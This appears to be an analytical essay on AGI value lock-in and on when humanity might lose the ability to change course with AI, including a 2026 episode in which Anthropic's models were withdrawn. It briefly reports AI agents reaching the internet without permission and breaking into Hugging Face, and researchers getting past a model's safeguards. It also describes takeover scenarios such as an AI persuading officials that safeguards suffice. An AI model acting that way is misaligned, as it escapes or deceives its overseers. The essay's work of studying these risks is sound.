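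Gaining the advantage might not require AGI, since a narrow system that could locate and disable every rival's nuclear weapons might be enough. Keeping it would be harder, because the leader would have to govern, and governing normally takes soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that many governments have fallen because the people they relied on turned against them or stood aside. Machines that did all of these jobs loyally, like the military machine Gubrud imagined, would remove that danger. AGI would therefore be much more useful to a leader who wanted to rule indefinitely than to one who only wanted to win a war.

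### Preserving values for millions of years

Even a ruler with no rivals eventually dies, and the successors may want something different. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could make it possible to preserve an institution's goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Their argument doesn't assume superintelligence, but they define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, which is a much higher standard than matching the median adult.

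They use "lock-in" for an event, such as human extinction, after which far fewer long-term outcomes remain likely. They are especially concerned with global value lock-in, after which every powerful actor has values from a narrow range and is very unlikely to adopt values outside it. Riedel had earlier defined lock-in using the idea of a "singleton", Bostrom's term for a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. *What is lock in* explains that, by Riedel's definition, values are locked in if an AGI singleton has them and they never change.

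Their argument begins with storage. Suppose each copy of a bit (a 0 or a 1) has a probability *p* of going wrong in a year, independently of the others. With three copies, a computer can compare them once a year and restore the value that most of them have. This fails only if at least two go wrong in the same year:

chance of failure = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

If *p* is 1%, the chance is about 0.03%. More copies reduce it very quickly. With 31 copies, the 1.4 terabytes of Kimi K3.1 Pro could last a million years with about a 1 in 34,000 chance of even one wrong bit. Engineers have more efficient methods than plain copying, but all of them rely on errors being mostly independent. An earthquake can destroy every copy in one building, so the copies have to be far apart.

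A perfectly preserved text can still be hard to apply to new situations. Finnveden and colleagues point out that nobody can ask the Bible's authors about technologies they never imagined. An institution with AGI could instead store whole artificial minds that had discussed its purpose with the founders at length, and consult them when new cases arise.

Those minds would also have to keep the same values while they learned about a changing world. Today's models have fixed parameters, so restoring an earlier version is easy, but a system that learned continually might gradually change its goals. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original mind, inform each one differently and let them debate. It could also reset its working systems often, or have other systems supervise them. If thinking about some subject might still change their values, a sufficiently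 conservative institution could forbid it.

Finally, the institution would need to survive its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create it and give it the means to defend itself. It could then build far more loyal AGI systems than any opposition could and watch everyone closely enough to prevent rivals. It could keep spare copies of everything it needed around the Earth, and later on other planets. The main remaining threats would be alien civilisations and eventually running out of usable resources.

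This would remove most of the causes that have brought down governments. Other countries defeated Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, but a world government would have no other countries to defeat it. Ageing may matter less than expected. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer if nobody aged. A lasting institution would therefore have to deal with all the other causes as well.

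Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution is feasible but do not claim that anyone is likely to build it. They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid but are less certain that AGI systems would have the intended values and keep them. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, lists lock-in among the weakest points of his case. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

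One reason for doubt is that nobody may be able to specify values precisely enough to preserve them. Suppose the founders want all major decisions to be democratic. Centuries later, a citizen makes a thousand digital copies of herself, each of which thinks and feels as she does. The founders' rule doesn't settle whether they get one vote or a thousand. The stored minds could give an answer, but it might not be the one the founders would have given. A majority vote among those minds can correct independent errors, but minds that came from the same training could all misunderstand the founders in the same way.

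This is a good reason to doubt that founders could get exactly the future they wanted, but a weaker reason to doubt lock-in. Error correction preserves whatever was stored, including mistakes. If the stored minds had slightly wrong values and the institution was powerful enough to defend them, people could be stuck with values that nobody chose.

Political resistance and rival powers are more likely to prevent lock-in, because they can stop the institution from becoming dominant. Countries that disagree about values would have to trust it with weapons that could be used against them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AGI might help overcome this obstacle too, since rivals could jointly design systems to enforce a compromise that none of them could later break. The institution also wouldn't have to be perfectly stable at first, since it might begin with arrangements meant to last a few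 decades and use that time to make itself more secure.

Without AGI, people can make institutions and rules last for centuries, but they have to persuade each new generation to maintain them. AGI matters for this kind of lock-in because it could maintain and enforce them without anyone's consent, although Finnveden and colleagues think AI well below human level in some areas might be enough. They also point out that an institution could resist every source of change except democratic votes or moral reflection. It could then permanently forbid a coup or the use of a catastrophic weapon, while leaving people free to change almost everything else.

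## Whether the point of no return comes before, with or after AGI

Metaculus's forecasters expect AGI in April 2030, but their question covers exams, conversation and a model car, not whether anyone could still switch the system off. The date of irreversibility therefore needs a separate forecast, which has to allow for the possibility that it never comes. For example, somemight see a 15% chance that people lose the ability to change course before AGI arrives, a 10% chance that they lose it within a year of its arrival, a 25% chance that they lose it later and a 50% chance that they keep it. Another person could expect AGI on the same date and give completely different probabilities.

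### Kokotajlo's argument

People planning careers in AI safety often asked when an AI would take over, meaning when it would have firm political control of the world. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now works at the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued in *The date of AI Takeover* (2020) that they should instead ask when they would lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly, which could happen years earlier.

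In one of his examples, a superhuman AGI is still confined to its developers' computers. Nobody knows how to make it safe, rivals will soon build their own versions, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. The AGI might need years to conquer anything, but it would already be too late to stop it.

One way to make the idea more exact is to measure how much difference people could still make:

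influence = P(good outcome if people try to change course) − P(good outcome if they don't)

Suppose this influence is 30 percentage points in 2026, 10 in 2028 and 1 in 2031, and an AI openly takes power in 2034. Someone who waited for the takeover would start to act three years after almost all the influence had gone. There is also no single day in this example on which people lost control. Kokotajlo accepts that the loss may be gradual and may even have begun already.

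Kokotajlo's definition concerns the influence of "AI risk reducers", a small group. This group could lose a political argument while voters, courts and governments kept the power to restrict AI, and those voters and officials might change their minds after a serious accident. The point of no return for society as a whole could therefore come later than the one he defined.

### Why growth is a poor signal

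Kokotajlo expects economic growth to be a poor guide to when the point of no return comes. Growth speeds up when AI has abilities that are useful across the economy and companies have had time to build products and factories around them, but losing control might require other abilities and a different amount of time.

Cost could easily separate the point of no return from the arrival of AGI. If an AI cost a million dollars a day to run, no company would use it to replace an accountant, but a government or a large political movement could afford one as a strategist. The AI might change who held power long before a cheaper version reached ordinary offices. A badly designed AI might not need power of its own at first. Kokotajlo suggests it could help persuade officials that the existing safeguards were good enough, which many respected people would already believe. Governments might also keep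 their best systems for themselves, in which case those systems would add little to the economy.

Kokotajlo offers European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world output was still on roughly its old trend. Growth did not pick up strongly until about 1850, so anyone who relied on it as a warning would have been at least 150 years late. The comparison is imperfect, as he says. Most colonies later became independent, so European rule was not permanent, although independence could not bring back the societies that conquest had destroyed.

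Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return could come before faster growth, at the same time, or years afterwards. His argument supports only the conclusion that normal growth is not much reassurance. He considers the market value of leading AI companies a better indicator. Share prices react sooner because they depend on expected profits, but a high price doesn't show whether anyone can still restrain the company.

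### The case that AGI is not a milestone

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AGI would be a turning point. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which clearly worked from the first explosion and changed world politics almost immediately. They expect no such clear threshold for AGI. They also expect no immediate effect, because companies would still have to develop products, train workers and reorganise, and governments would have to write laws. This process took decades with electricity and computers.

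Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability, meaning how well it solves the tasks people give it, from its power to change the world around it. A model may correctly list the chemicals a laboratory needs, but it can buy them only if someone connects it to the laboratory's account. They argue that people can refuse to make such connections however capable AI becomes, and that businesses have good reasons to supervise it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see no level of capability at which control becomes impossible.

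Distinguishing capability from power is useful, but the two are not fully independent. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 reached the internet without permission, so they gained some power that nobody had given them.

Slow adoption is also evidence only against a sudden point of no return. Electricity took decades to spread, and no modern country could now manage without it. If people adopt AI just as slowly, they will have more time to notice a problem, but they may still become unable to give AI up.

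Narayanan and Kapoor allow that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, and they want early-warning systems for it. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, repeats that their view holds "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to them, predicts one within two to ten years. But in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article in Asterisk, both sides expect continuous progress. Only Kokotajlo and his colleagues think it will accelerate rapidly around the time AI automates AI research.

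### Karpathy and Altman on a smooth transition

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving cars until 2022, told Patel in October 2025 that he expected AGI to blend into economic growth of about 2% a year. He had looked for the effects of computers and the iPhone in growth figures and found none, because both spread so gradually. He expects the same of AI. In a call centre, for example, AI might handle 80% of the work while people do the rest and supervise it.

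Patel replied that AGI would be different because it would be labour itself. Billions of extra minds could invent things and start companies, and he imagined growth of 20%. At 20% a year, an economy doubles in less than four years, compared with 35 years at 2%. Patel also pointed out that growth rose about tenfold in the Industrial Revolution without any single decisive invention, so a smooth process can still lead to much faster growth.

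Economic data should eventually show which of them was right about growth, but not whether people could still change course. Karpathy expects ordinary growth, but he also thinks a gradual loss of control and understanding is the most likely outcome. He imagines many AI systems that act for different people, compete with one another and slowly become more autonomous. Each owner might control their own system while society as a whole could no longer get the results it wanted. His forecast therefore supports Kokotajlo's claim that growth can look normal while people lose control.

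Sam Altman seemed to place the point of no return in the past when he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Nothing that crosses a black hole's event horizon can escape. Altman's evidence was that hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT every day, that some scientists said AI had made them two or three times as productive, and that AI was helping to improve AI. This is reasonable evidence that a takeoff had started, but it doesn't show that nobody could stop it.

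The rest of the essay doesn't fit the literal meaning either. Altman wants society to set broad limits on how people use AI and to prevent any person, company or country from having too much control of superintelligence. Nobody could do either from beyond a real event horizon. He also expects people to experience the change as "one smooth curve", with each new wonder soon becoming routine. In July 2026 he went further and said, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Jack Clark of Anthropic made a similar claim in an October speech, but he too called for foresight and restraint (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). Both men seem to be describing the start of very rapid change that people might still be able to direct.

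Even Kokotajlo, who is much more worried, doesn't think it is too late to prevent a loss of control. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, he says people will probably lose control within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially. He thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to become fully automated in 2027. He also puts the chance that better software alone will produce an explosive feedback loop in the next three years above 50%, while Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind puts it at only 10–20%.

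Different observations would support each of these views:

| View | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: people may lose control before growth changes | Attempts to restrict AI fail while the economy looks normal | Governments keep restricting AI successfully as it becomes more capable |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: AGI brings no critical point | Capabilities jump, but adoption stays slow and supervision continues | A system gains power that nobody gave it, and people can't take it back |
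| Karpathy: AGI blends into existing growth | Growth stays near 2% for years after AI can do most office work | Growth rises to 10% or more and stays there |
| Altman, read literally: people can't turn back | A serious attempt to stop, with wide support, fails | Such an attempt succeeds |

### Losing choices without AGI and keeping them with it

Two of Kokotajlo's three examples involve only weak or narrow AI. In one, narrow systems throughout the economy earn so much money that their owners can defeat any attempt to slow development. In the other, AI is good at little except persuasion, but factions use it so effectively that governments can no longer consider the risks calmly.

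Persuasion could decide an issue even if it changed few minds. If 53% of voters wanted strict limits on AI and a campaign turned four in every 100 voters against them, support would fall to 49%. Supporters of the limits could use the same tools, so they could later win back a majority unless their opponents kept an advantage in money, data or software.

Relying on AI to run infrastructure could close off choices even if the AI never persuaded anybody. One program might balance a country's electricity supply, another process its payments and a third schedule its freight. None of them could do another's job, so none would be anywhere near AGI. But if the people who used to do this work had retired without training replacements, the country might run short of food within days of switching the programs off. Its government would have the legal right to switch them off but no practical way to do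 it.

AGI could also arrive while people can still change course. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in Keep the Future Human that AI is most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system could be highly general and intelligent but only answer questions. A hospital might consult it about every patient while doctors continued to make the decisions and practise their skills. If the hospital switched it off, patients would get worse advice but still be treated.

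AGI could be kept in an advisory role, but competition pushes companies to let AI act without approval, and Aguirre notes that developers are moving from tools to autonomous agents. People would probably need rules to keep AGI in that role, and would have to adopt them before coming to depend on more autonomous systems.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government unintentionally tested how quickly a company could withdraw an advanced model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos was available only to a small number of trusted organisations. On 12 June, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received an order that barred all foreign nationals from using either.

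Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, although the order did not directly require it to cut off Americans. The company complied, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over what it considered a minor problem.

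Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way round Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed the change.

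The episode is good evidence that a government can reverse a release when one company runs the model on computers it controls and obeys the law. The government didn't need a new treaty or a long court case, and it acted against one of the most capable models in the world. Anthropic complied even though it had a commercial reason to resist.

It was an easy case in other ways. The models had been available for only three days, so few people could have come to depend on them, and customers still had Anthropic's older models. Fable and Mythos came back after 19 days, so the order didn't test whether the government could keep a popular model off the market for years. It also didn't test whether a model would resist being switched off.

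The withdrawal did not remove the capability that had caused the alarm. Every other model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic wanted its product back, but if its results are right, the public had access to the ability for all 19 days. Anthropic also kept the models' weights and the knowledge of how to train them, and the order didn't stop rivals from developing their own models. In September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

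To reverse the capability itself, the government would have had to make Anthropic destroy every copy of the weights, stop it from training a replacement, and impose the same restrictions on its competitors, including those abroad. Nobody attempted this in June, so the episode can't show whether it would have worked.

### Four questions for December 2026

We can provisionally judge whether people have passed a point of no return by asking four questions. Can people shut off or recall the AI systems? Could society function without these systems? Can people change the systems' successors? Do those who want to reverse course still have the power to do it?

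By December 2026, the answer to the first question depended on who held the weights. Anthropic could disable Fable within hours, and OpenAI could shut down the models that attacked Hugging Face. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that those models had been trying to complete a task people had given them and had shown no ability to sustain themselves. But nobody could recall Kimi K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot had published its weights. Even a closed model can't be switched off in response to a problem until someone notices the problem, and OpenAI admitted that Astra was harder to monitor.

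Society could probably still function without advanced AI, although nobody had tried. ChatGPT was only four years old, so most people who had done their jobs without such systems were still of working age. Claude Fable 5.2 failed at most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so people still had to do that work. Giving up AI would have been hardest where it had already taken over much of the work, as in programming. An organisation could measure its dependence by working without AI for a week each year and recording what went wrong. If more went wrong each year, that would be an early warning that the organisation was losing its ability to work without AI.

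People could still change the next generation of models. Anthropic built its new classifier in less than three weeks, and Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data for K3.1 Pro. But AI was doing more of the research, and OpenAI had given other models a significant role in supervising Astra's training. If people can no longer check that work, they could keep the formal right to change the next models without knowing what to change. This answer could change faster than the others, especially if Kokotajlo is right about 2027.

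The fourth question matters most, because people who have kept their power can retrain workers, restrict chips or order a company to change its models. In June the US government clearly had such power over Anthropic, but its order had no force over Moonshot. Withdrawing advanced AI everywhere would require an agreement that included at least the United States and China. Patel reports that Kokotajlo and Erdil, despite their different forecasts, both think the United States should stop antagonising China if a treaty may be necessary. Nobody had seriously attempted a worldwide withdrawal by December, so there was no evidence that governments had lost the power to carry one out together, or that they could agree to do it.

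These answers suggest that people had passed a point of no return for particular published models but could still steer AI as a whole. If Greg Brockman was right that OpenAI had reached AGI by September, AGI arrived while people still had that ability.
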